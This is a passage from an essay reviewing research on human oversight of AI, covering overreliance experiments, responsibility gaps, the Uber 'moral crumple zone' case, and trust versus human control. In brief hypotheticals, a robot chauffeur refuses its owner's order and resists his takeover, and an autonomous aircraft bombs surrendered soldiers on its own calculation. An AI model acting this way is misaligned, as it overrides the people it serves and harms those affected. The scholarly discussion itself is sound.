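One remedy for overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with designs that delayed the AI's answer or showed it only on request. Their 199 participants judged the nutritional content of meals with advice that was sometimes wrong. These designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than designs that showed a recommendation with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

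Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read animals' X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower.

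Deciding first may raise both the share of errors that a person corrects and the share of correct outputs that she spoils. The net effect is good if the software is often wrong or its errors are much worse than hers, and bad if it is nearly always right. A hospital that records radiologists' first answers can also see how often the software changed their minds and whether the change was for the better.

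Milder measures have had less effect. According to Hattab (2026), in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, work by Fernandes and colleagues suggests that presenting the AI as a "teammate" or as a "tool" does not improve people's judgement of their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback that prompted people to reflect on their thinking led them to delegate less of it to an AI assistant, but did not make them noticeably better at predicting their scores. Less delegation may be enough for a school that wants students to practise, but a supervisor also has to know which outputs to reject.

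Twenty hours of training, including lessons on evaluating AI output critically, did not stop the planted errors from misleading the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations, but they did not necessarily get better at rejecting its errors.

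Dividing the work between a person and an AI seems more promising than having the person recheck all of it. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average gain over the better of the two working alone was 0.22, too uncertain to rule out chance. By 2026, with more evidence, they found that combinations with some division of labour did significantly better than others. They warn that these experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, so the division may not be the cause.

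In colonoscopy, the work is already divided between software that marks suspicious spots and a doctor who steers the camera and decides what to remove. With the software, less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found growths in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9% before they had it. Experienced doctors found no more than before. Because the software cannot perform a colonoscopy alone, the pair cannot be compared with the better of the doctor or the software working alone, and meta-analyses that require this comparison leave such cases out.

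Where radiologists and an aneurysm detector can each do the whole job, a hospital could divide the cases between them instead. It could test them separately on scans with known diagnoses, sorted by type of scanner and type of bulge. Radiologists might turn out to be better on images from an unusual scanner, as people were with birds, and the detector better on routine ones. The hospital could then let radiologists make the final decision on the unusual images and require a second opinion before anyone overruled the detector on the routine ones. It would have to repeat the test after every major update, because the more accurate the detector becomes, the more accurate a person must be to improve on it.

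## Can AI cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

If people often fail to catch the errors of an accurate system, it may be unfair to blame them for those errors. After the patient's stroke, the radiologist could say that she had only a few minutes for the scan and no way of telling a false mark from a true one. The detector's engineers could say that they had tested it thoroughly and could not have foreseen its error on this artery. If everyone involved has an equally good excuse, nobody is responsible for the stroke. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether such gaps exist and whether they would matter.

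### The argument for a gap

People usually hold the operator of a machine responsible when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible when it does not. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Users learn from instructions, even unwritten ones, what a product will do, and this gives them control over it.

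Matthias thinks this practice stops working when machines learn. One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. It is intended for places without an experienced pathologist, so no expert can check its results. The designers made the software very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this causes more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the software's limits beforehand.

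His general argument can be put in four steps:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The manufacturer of a learning system cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned.
3. The operator often cannot control it either, because it works too fast, handles too many variables or has information that she lacks.
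4. Therefore, when such a system causes harm, there may be nobody whom others can fairly hold responsible.

Matthias supports the second step with the example of lifts that learn by trial and error in a 90-floor office tower. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the lifts should learn to wait there and then stop when it ends. They can only learn this by making mistakes. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach a minimum, but not that the lifts won't leave an executive waiting for half an hour on a particular day. A detector that stops learning before a hospital buys it is more stable, but its engineers still cannot read what its neural network has learned and can only test how it behaves.

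Robert Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine has identified them correctly, but perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

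1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less responsibility its designers and the officer who launched it bear for what it does.
3. The weapon itself cannot bear responsibility, because nobody can punish it.
4. Therefore nobody can justly answer for the deaths that a highly autonomous weapon causes, and armies should not use one.

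Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people when nobody is answerable for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He accepts that an army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but objects that officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

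The second premise is the most doubtful. Sparrow thinks ordinary "fire and forget" missiles raise no new problem, so his argument works only if a machine can be independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but unable to bear any itself. A critic could reply that if the machine is not a moral agent, launching it is still the commander's act, and she is responsible for releasing something so unpredictable. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies can use the chain of command to determine who is responsible.

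### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken, only one of which concerns blame.

A culpability gap occurs when a wrong is done and there is nobody to blame for it. Suppose an automated car causes an avoidable crash. Its behaviour depends on the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers and the agencies that set standards and regulate traffic. Each person or organisation involved may have a legitimate excuse, because none could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. The same problem arises in large bureaucracies without any AI, and political theorists call it the problem of many hands.

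A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their actions to each other. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell her patient why she made a particular diagnosis. The patient may want to understand what she did without suspecting her of wrongdoing, just as one might ask a friend why she turned down a job.

Officials also have a duty to explain their decisions to the public, and when they cannot, there is a public accountability gap. Some US states allocated welfare benefits using software from private contractors, who could not or would not explain its mistakes. Such software also moves discretion from case managers to programmers and data analysts, so citizens can no longer meet the people who exercise that discretion. Even a program simple enough for anyone to understand can create this gap if the company keeps it secret.

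An active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who does not recognise this duty because she sincerely believes that her product makes life more comfortable and that its effects on privacy are not her concern. Others recognise their duty but cannot fulfil it. Soldiers, for example, may know the laws of war but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

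### Is the culpability gap the least serious?

Some authors think the debate has focused on the wrong gap. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that worries about culpability are overstated, because some terrible accidents are nobody's fault. If a pedestrian runs in front of a careful driver who has no time to stop, nobody needs to find a culprit. In other cases, Khomkhunsorn argues, partial or indirect control is enough for blame, and Matthias is wrong to require full and direct control.

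The other gaps can also cause further harm. According to Khomkhunsorn, people who rely too heavily on AI may stop seeing its results as their own. They then feel no need to explain those results and lose sight of their duty to prevent bad ones. A radiologist who thinks of a report as the software's work is likely to check the next one less carefully, whether or not anyone blames her for the last one.

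Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would accept some culpability gaps. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's summary, they argue that society tolerates occasional bridge collapses when everyone took reasonable precautions. It can also tolerate AI accidents if the technology reduces overall risk, keeps the risk to each person low and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the argument assumes we know what reasonable precautions are. Engineers have settled standards for bridges, while lawyers are still debating what a developer should foresee when an AI system behaves in unexpected ways.

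Blame can also prevent harm by giving people a reason to be careful. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager who rejects a Black woman's job application because of her race and gender. He is plainly to blame. If a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reasons, perhaps nobody is to blame, and the company's staff have less reason to check its rankings. A culpability gap can therefore contribute to an active responsibility gap. The culpability gap seems the least serious of the four only where something else, such as professional pride or regular inspections, keeps people careful.

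### Tracing fault to earlier choices

A common reply to Matthias is that he looks for blame too late in the chain of events. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Either the harm is blameless, in which case no blame is missing, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. The choice that matters may come long before the harm, like the drunk driver's decision to drink. The developer of an aneurysm detector may have decided not to test it on infundibula, and a hospital manager may have decided how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour.

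This reply is strongest when people know how often a system fails. Matthias considers statistics useless for assigning responsibility, because the fact that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But a company that knowingly sold brakes that fail in 3% of cars would be to blame for the crashes, even though it could not say which cars would crash. Matthias also allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. So although his second step shows that nobody could foresee the particular error, blame often does not require that foresight.

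Some cases remain difficult. Baum and colleagues point out that nobody is indirectly to blame for discrimination that nobody could foresee. Even if the developer is to blame, the many companies that use the product may apply it carelessly because they will not be blamed. A disaster can also result from many small lapses, none of which deserves much blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) note in *Artificial agents* that many philosophers would then blame the organisation itself, because they regard organisations as moral agents. On that view, a patient could blame the hospital without finding a guilty employee.

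If nobody could have foreseen the harm an AI caused and nobody was careless, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it an accident. Anyone who believes such cases create a responsibility gap has to explain why the harm calls for blame when an equally unforeseeable bridge collapse does not.

### Too many people to hold responsible

Maximilian Kiener thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility. In *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024), he argues that people must answer for a harm if they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. He imagines that Carol writes the software for Dan's automated car. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither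 the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

On Kiener's account, Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash, as must any testers, safety consultants, interface designers and regulators who contributed to it. Adding more people doesn't excuse anyone, because a person either owes an answer or does not. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, by contrast, can fall as the number of contributors grows.

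When many people are responsible for a harm, the victim cannot realistically question all of them, but choosing a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that it would help if someone volunteered, since others could then hold that person answerable without treating them unfairly. Nyholm and Lang accept that opaque AI in healthcare creates responsibility gaps, and similarly argue that the people involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. For example, a hospital could name a senior doctor to meet any patient harmed after a software error and explain what happened.

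One objection is that owing an answer is much less than being to blame, so a culpability gap could remain. Kiener replies that if people had a fair and workable way of holding each other answerable, they would no longer need to look for blame in every case. Blame would still be appropriate if an inquiry found someone at fault. Answerability works well for a patient who wants an explanation. It is less convincing as a way of making people careful, because on Kiener's account a faultless person can sometimes fulfil the duty to answer by saying that they did their best and the failure was beyond their control. The inquiry must be good enough to find out whether that is true.

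### Control gaps

In their 2024 paper, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp prefer to ask whether a system is safe enough rather than who is to blame for the harm it causes. They say a control gap exists when an agent's causal control over events exceeds its moral control, meaning its ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An automated car has causal control over where it goes. If it can't respond to a child in the road as a good driver would, it exposes people to an unacceptable risk, and those who build and run it have a duty to close the gap.

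Their paper lists four ways to do so: make the machine a moral agent, put it under meaningful human control, engineer it to be safe, or control it by social means. A hospital whose detector confuses infundibula with aneurysms could buy a better detector or give its radiologists more time and information. Either would be worth doing even if the hospital already knew whom to blame for the next stroke.

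This is more useful to designers because it applies before anyone is hurt. But it does little for a patient who has already had a stroke and wants to know why. It also requires a standard of acceptable risk, so it faces the same difficulty that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise against Simpson and Müller. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the old concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which would keep both concerns but separate them.

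### Could a gap be a good thing?

John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, as when a doctor has one organ and two patients who need it. Whoever decides must live with having failed someone. People can deny that the choice is tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and bear the burden. Danaher thinks passing it to a machine is less burdensome than passing it to a person, because machines do not suffer from having chosen, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

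Relieving the doctor may leave the family worse off, since they may want someone to explain why their relative did not get the organ. Somebody must also decide how the software weighs age, urgency and time on the waiting list, so its designers take on part of the burden. Danaher's argument is strongest when the options really are balanced and the public has openly agreed to the procedure, as people might agree to draw lots. It does not apply to the radiologist's case, because there was a right answer about the patient's artery.

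### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on an operator who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, she notes that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself under the supervision of a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez was looking at her phone for much of the time before the crash. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly,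 supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Vasquez could have watched the road and might then have prevented the death, so she was not a pure crumple zone. But Uber had designed her job, and Bainbridge's work on monitoring suggests that people predictably do such jobs badly. It seems fair to blame her for looking away, but not that she was the only one to face criminal punishment. Her case also shows how someone can be to blame even when much of the responsibility for making the system safe lies with others.

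Outsiders may hold an operator responsible even when the operator lacked control. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineer David Abbink describes simulation studies of automated driving in which people called the driver responsible even when they knew the driver could not reasonably be held responsible.

### Whom do people blame?

Surveys can help predict who will be blamed, but they can't establish who deserves blame, because a majority can be unfair. Matthias argues that blaming people who lack enough control conflicts with "our sense of justice", and researchers can also use surveys to check how widely people share that sense.

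For *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked Americans about decisions on whether to release defendants on bail. Each participant read eight short cases based on real defendants in Florida. In one experiment, with 200 participants, a human or an AI program advised a judge. In the other, with 194 participants, a human or an AI program made the decision. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements about eight kinds of responsibility.

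Participants assigned similar levels of causal responsibility, blame and liability to humans and AI. But they thought humans had more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task, and they wanted both humans and AI to justify their decisions. Blame and liability got the lowest ratings, so the similarity does not mean that people were eager to blame the AI. The participants were younger, more educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

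Survey participants agreed that an AI program "should compensate those harmed", which shows that ordinary judgements can be a poor guide to policy. Such a program has no money, so a law based on this judgement would leave victims with nothing. Participants may have meant that somebody behind the program should pay, but the survey did not ask about its developer or the court that used it.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments with a total of 780 participants, part of a series of studies with about 3,700. In both experiments, an AI system in a hospital wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

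In the first experiment, participants judged the nurse almost the same whether she had to authorise the system's decisions (a gate) or could only intervene in them (a switch). They judged her very differently if she had no role once the system was running. The difference between a gate and a switch seems to matter little to people assigning blame, although it matters a lot for what happens when a supervisor falls asleep.

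The second experiment varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board slightly more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse's responsibility hardly changed. People apparently recognise that managers and designers can be at fault without thinking that this excuses the nurse. This fits Kiener's view that responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. But if the nurse had no fair chance of spotting the error, the result is also consistent with a moral crumple zone.

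Operators' own feelings of responsibility are no more reliable. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had disabled all but four, two or one. Participants left with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

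The researchers had arranged for the drone to crash in the last emergency whatever anyone chose. Participants with six options could not prevent that crash, and neither could those with one, but those with six felt more responsible. Earlier rounds may explain part of the difference, because participants with several options had made more mistakes by then. Still, the result suggests that having a choice can make people feel responsible even when none of the options would help.

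Removing options improved decisions only when it left people a single action, which was also when they felt less responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to preserve an overseer's feeling of responsibility with pseudo-choices. For example, a hospital could give its radiologist a "disagree" button that changes nothing. She might blame herself for the next stroke, and the public might blame her too, although she could not have prevented it.

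## Is human control a better aim than trust?

A "disagree" button that changes nothing could still reassure patients, because a doctor appears to be checking the software. People tend to trust an AI system more at first if they hear that a human is in the loop. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, raises the concern that this oversight may lead people to trust AI too much.

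Hattab goes further and calls the whole focus on trustworthy AI "a dangerous distraction". He thinks designers of high-stakes systems should preserve people's causal control instead.

### The argument for control

Hattab's argument has five steps:

1. The trustworthy AI programme treats the main problem as one of getting people to believe in a system.
2. People can believe in a system more than its performance justifies, and such overtrust is a known source of error.
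3. To prevent errors, people need agency: they must be able to form an intention, act on it, and perceive and understand the effect.
4. AI weakens agency, because users often cannot tell what the system is doing or what their own intervention will change.
5. Designers should therefore preserve causal control, and judge a system by how well and how safely the person and the AI perform together.

His main example of misplaced belief is the Therac-25, a radiation machine. When it displayed "Malfunction 54", operators assumed the fault was harmless and gave the dose again. He thinks asking people to believe in AI repeats this mistake.

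A system can also leave someone with only part of the agency that Hattab describes. Suppose the radiologist decides that a mark is false, clicks to dismiss it and sees it disappear. She does not know that the software has already moved the patient to the urgent list, or that her click does not reverse that. She has formed an intention and acted on it, but she is wrong about what her click did.

Hattab explains this problem using the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that every technology that extends a human ability also takes something away. The car extended the foot but weakened the habit of walking. AI extends thinking, but Hattab believes it cuts people off from the link between their actions and the results. They then face a double uncertainty, since the software's output is only probable and they do not know how it will respond to them. He proposes a three-layer design to restore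 the link.

The argument gives good reasons not to measure a system's safety by asking users how much they trust it. Its first step is the weakest, because much of the research on trust was never meant to make people believe in machines.

### The case for trust

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The expert group that wrote them listed seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. On the first, PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes the group as saying that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making". A detector that hid the effects of a radiologist's clicks would fall short of several of these requirements, so Hattab's aim is already part of the programme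 he criticises.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch and Swiss researchers objected to the framework while the guidelines were still a draft, in a comment titled *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. A hospital also cannot learn from a list of seven requirements what to do when two of them conflict, as when a radiologist's power to overrule the software makes diagnoses less accurate.

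Engineers had a more precise aim long before the guidelines. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

Their reason is that people can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Hattab concentrates on errors like the crew's, but a radiologist who dismisses a correct mark can also harm a patient.

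Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two finer standards, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust follows differences in capability. If a new version of the detector makes half as many errors and the radiologist trusts it only slightly more, her trust has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or situations. Her trust has high specificity if she trusts the detector on large bulges but not on tiny ones, provided that its accuracy differs in this way.

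The studies that Lee and See review suggest people can adjust their trust sensibly. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people were willing to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. But irrelevant features also affected trust. Readers found a research article more trustworthy when it came with a formal photograph of its author, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. These results support Hattab's view that a high trust score is not a sign of success. They also give designers a reason to keep studying trust, because an attractive display could lead people to rely on a bad system.

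Trust is also unavoidable because nobody can check everything they depend on. The patient cannot read the scan or test the detector. Even if an interface gave the radiologist perfect control, the patient would still have no control and would have to trust her. Bücker, Düwell and colleagues, in *Trust, Responsibility, and Digital Governance* (2026), give the example of a physician who looks up a medicine on a computer and cannot judge how much the pharmaceutical industry has influenced the program.

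Bücker and colleagues care about whether a tool leaves its users able to do their own part competently. They do not conclude that everyone should learn computer science, since voters can take part in an election without knowing how vote counting works, and drivers can drive responsibly without a mechanic's skills. Some medical software leaves doctors able to do their part, while other software in effect takes over the decision, and a patient who suspects this has a reason not to trust the doctor. On this view, a doctor's control over her tools is part of what makes it reasonable for patients to trust her.

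Even the radiologist's control would depend on trust, because she would have to rely on an interface's prediction of what would happen if she dismissed a mark. Hattab himself warns that without suitable data, an interface built for agency could present "causal mirages". The radiologist would need to know how often the predictions were wrong, which is a question of calibration.

Researchers also often work on both aims at once. In *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI* (2024), Belle, Chockler and colleagues report on a seminar about making autonomous systems trustworthy. They describe causality as central to defining responsibility, and participants discussed using causal models to assign blame and measure harm.

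### Reliance without trust

Some philosophers reject the language of trust for a different reason from Hattab's. Ryan (*In AI We Trust*, 2020) agrees with Hatherley that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The European expert group wanted the technology, the organisations behind it and the wider system around it to be trustworthy. Ryan accepts that people can trust organisations, but thinks the group was wrong to include the technology.

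He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but it would be odd to call him trustworthy, because trust depends on why someone behaves well. Ryan thinks software fails this condition too, for much the same reasons as Hatherley. Andreas Kaminski, an editor of Bücker and colleagues' volume, disagrees that trust in technology must therefore be reduced to reliability, and develops a concept of it that does not treat machines as people.

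Ryan's more important claim for the study of control is that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If a car crashes because of a software fault, he thinks the manufacturer should answer for it, even if nobody intended the software to behave that way. A company that advertises a "trustworthy" car might find it easier to blame the car for the crash, but the expert group also made accountability a requirement. Showing that the word has the effect Ryan fears would require evidence about how companies, courts or customers use it.

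Replacing trust with reliability would not give people control. Ryan discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's story about a future car with a robot chauffeur. The owner needs to get his wife to hospital and tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take over. The robot is doing what its makers designed it to do, so making it more reliable would only make it refuse more consistently.

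### Planning for distrust

The sexist employer's staff do not trust him, but the law protects them by giving him a reason to behave. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka thought that democracies work in a similar way, through what is known as institutionalised distrust. Because officials may be incompetent or corrupt, democracies hold elections, divide powers and let courts overrule governments. Citizens can then reasonably trust the system as a whole.

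Governments can apply the same idea to the people who oversee AI, since overseers may lack skill or have bad incentives. Before a public agency uses a system, it could have to show by experiment that its overseers catch errors. Auditors could rotate, so that none depends on repeat business from one developer. Important decisions could require several people, as jury verdicts do. The rules could also limit each body's powers, let people appeal and make agencies publish how well their overseers perform.

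These safeguards can work against each other. Rotation makes auditors harder to influence but may remove them just as they become skilled, and a group can amplify its members' errors as well as cancel them out. Still, this approach protects people whom a better interface cannot help. The patient has no controls to operate but can benefit if an independent body tests the hospital's detector and radiologists.

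*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) applies a related idea to individual users, treating justified distrust as a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects human autonomy. Lee and See use "distrust" differently, to mean trust that falls short of a system's real capabilities and is therefore always a mistake. A radiologist who doubts the detector's marks on tiny bulges because it often gets them wrong has healthy distrust in the ordinary sense, but Lee and See would call her trust well calibrated.

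### When the machine does better alone

Hattab's view is closer to the calibrated-trust view than his criticism suggests. On both views, people should not trust a machine blindly, and the goal is for the person and the machine to perform well together. As long as the radiologist improves on the detector, an engineer could follow either view and build much the same system.

The difficulty comes when a clinician overrules more of a detector's correct marks than she corrects of its errors. If joint performance is the test, the hospital should take away her power to overrule it.

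Perfectly calibrated trust can also leave a person with almost no influence over the outcome. If the detector is much better than she is and she knows it, she should follow it almost every time.

Hattab acknowledges that combinations of people and AI often do worse than AI alone, citing the 2024 meta-analysis that found this. He attributes it to systems that leave people unable to act competently, which suggests that better design could solve the problem. In some tasks it might, but an interface that shows a radiologist the detector's findings and confidence level cannot give her the skill to recognize aneurysms if she lacks it.

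He also writes, "We believe that humans should maintain control", but his performance test cannot support that as a general rule. If control matters only because it produces good results, a hospital should give it up wherever it makes results worse. If control matters for another reason, performance cannot be the only test, and somebody has to decide how many extra errors to accept in order to keep it.

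Lee and See recommend that people give automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. Aircraft makers have differed on this. Airbus built systems that can overrule a pilot to prevent an error, while Boeing preferred to let pilots override the automation.

Lee and See also point out that a less accurate machine may lead to better performance, because simpler software may be easier to rely on appropriately than more accurate, complex software. For example, an opaque detector might score 95 alone and 94 with the radiologist, while a simpler one scores 93 alone and 97 with her because she can see when it is likely to be wrong. The hospital should then choose the simpler detector and keep her in charge. This is the strongest case for Hattab's approach, but it holds only if she raises the simpler detector's score above 95. If she could raise it only to 94, the hospital would do better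 to use the opaque detector without her.

Control is therefore a better aim than increasing people's trust. But it is clearly better than calibrated trust only if there is a reason to keep people in control even when this lowers average performance. Four possible reasons are error correction, accountability, dignity and legitimacy.

### Error correction and accountability

A person who lowers average accuracy might still prevent a disaster. A hundred hospitals that use the same detector may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a hundred radiologists are likely to make different mistakes. If a software update makes the detector miss a common type of aneurysm, radiologists who still read scans themselves may notice before many patients suffer, a benefit that a test on ordinary cases would not show.

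This argument is still about performance, but it covers rare and severe errors as well as common ones. It holds only if people have information or skills that the software lacks, enough practice to keep those skills, and the power to stop the system. Radiologists would not have to approve every report. It might be enough for a few of them to read a random sample of scans without seeing the detector's marks, and to withdraw the detector if their findings diverge from its findings.

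A different reason for human control is that someone should be accountable for what happens. That person must understand the system well enough to explain its use and have the authority to change it. The head of radiology could meet these requirements by choosing the detector, approving its threshold and reviewing its errors, even if nobody overruled individual marks.

Putting a radiologist in charge of each mark the AI makes on a scan would improve accountability only if she could tell good marks from bad ones. Otherwise she would be a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for errors she had little power to prevent. Accountability is therefore often a reason to move control to managers and developers, who can influence thousands of cases, rather than give a formal veto to the last person in the chain.

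### Do people deserve a human decision?

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues from dignity that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, even if AI would reach the same conclusion as a human expert. She focuses mainly on decision-makers, such as judges and doctors, who already have duties to the people they decide about.

Susienka's argument starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect everyone deserves simply as a person. She thinks a judge who sentences a defendant to life in prison shows this respect only by understanding what the sentence will mean for this defendant, endorsing the sentence and taking responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, software cannot bear it because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability, and a judge who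 merely reads out the software's sentence does not bear it either.

This differs from a responsibility gap. The sentence may be correct, and everyone may know who the judge is, but nobody has taken the decision as their own.

Susienka thinks handing over decisions also degrades the people who used to make them. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her may start to wonder whether the law is right. If software applies the law, she has less occasion to question it. Susienka draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy weakens when citizens no longer feel effectively responsible for their society.

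A common compromise is to let software decide and allow a person to override it. Susienka doubts that this is enough, because people under pressure to conform will rarely override the software, and because the arrangement distances them from those affected. Her argument requires that the person have time to consider the case, be free to decide otherwise and, ideally, explain the decision to the people affected, which is more than most oversight schemes provide. Being human is not enough for an overworked judge to bear the moral weight of a sentence decided in two minutes.

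The most serious objection is that human decisions may be less accurate. Susienka's argument is strongest when AI and people are equally accurate, because choosing a human then adds no errors. But if judges were wrong in 10% of cases and software in 5%, human judges would make 50 more errors per 1,000 defendants, and many defendants might prefer a correct decision to a respectful one. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She also would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, as someone who has suffered biased treatment in court might. The right she defends to a human decision is therefore best understood as one that people can waive.

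She also objects that AI treats people as data points, and claims that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". That goes too far, because a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of stroke also relies on what happened to similar patients, and the estimate can help the patient choose. A more defensible claim is that people are entitled to have someone consider whether the general pattern fits them.

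In the radiologist's case, the argument from dignity supports human control over some steps but not others. Whether a bulge is an aneurysm is a question of fact, and a patient has little reason to want a less accurate answer from a human. The decision to risk a catheter procedure also depends on what the patient fears, hopes for and is willing to endure. A doctor can show recognition respect by discussing that decision with the patient, even if software read the scan.

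### Legitimacy

Legitimacy concerns an institution's right to make a decision. A defendant who thinks a sentence is wrong may still accept it because an elected legislature made the law, the judge gave reasons and a higher court can hear an appeal. For AI-assisted decisions to be legitimate in this way, the public must have some say in whether and how officials use the software. People must also be able to learn the reasons for a decision and appeal to someone who can reverse it.

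Having a person approve each output does little to meet these conditions. If a welfare agency uses a secret formula, a clerk clicking "approve" on each decision does not make those decisions legitimate. An automated system whose rules the legislature debated in public might have a better claim to legitimacy, as long as appeals work. Legitimacy therefore requires that people control the rules and can correct the results, but not always that a person makes the initial decision.

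Public approval can also count against human control. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI. She takes this as a reason to ask why people have lost trust in one another and in their institutions. If legitimacy came from majority approval alone, such a majority could legitimately give control away for good. Anyone who wants to base human control on legitimacy must therefore add that people should always be able to take back any authority they give a machine.

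## What must an interface show the person and let them do?

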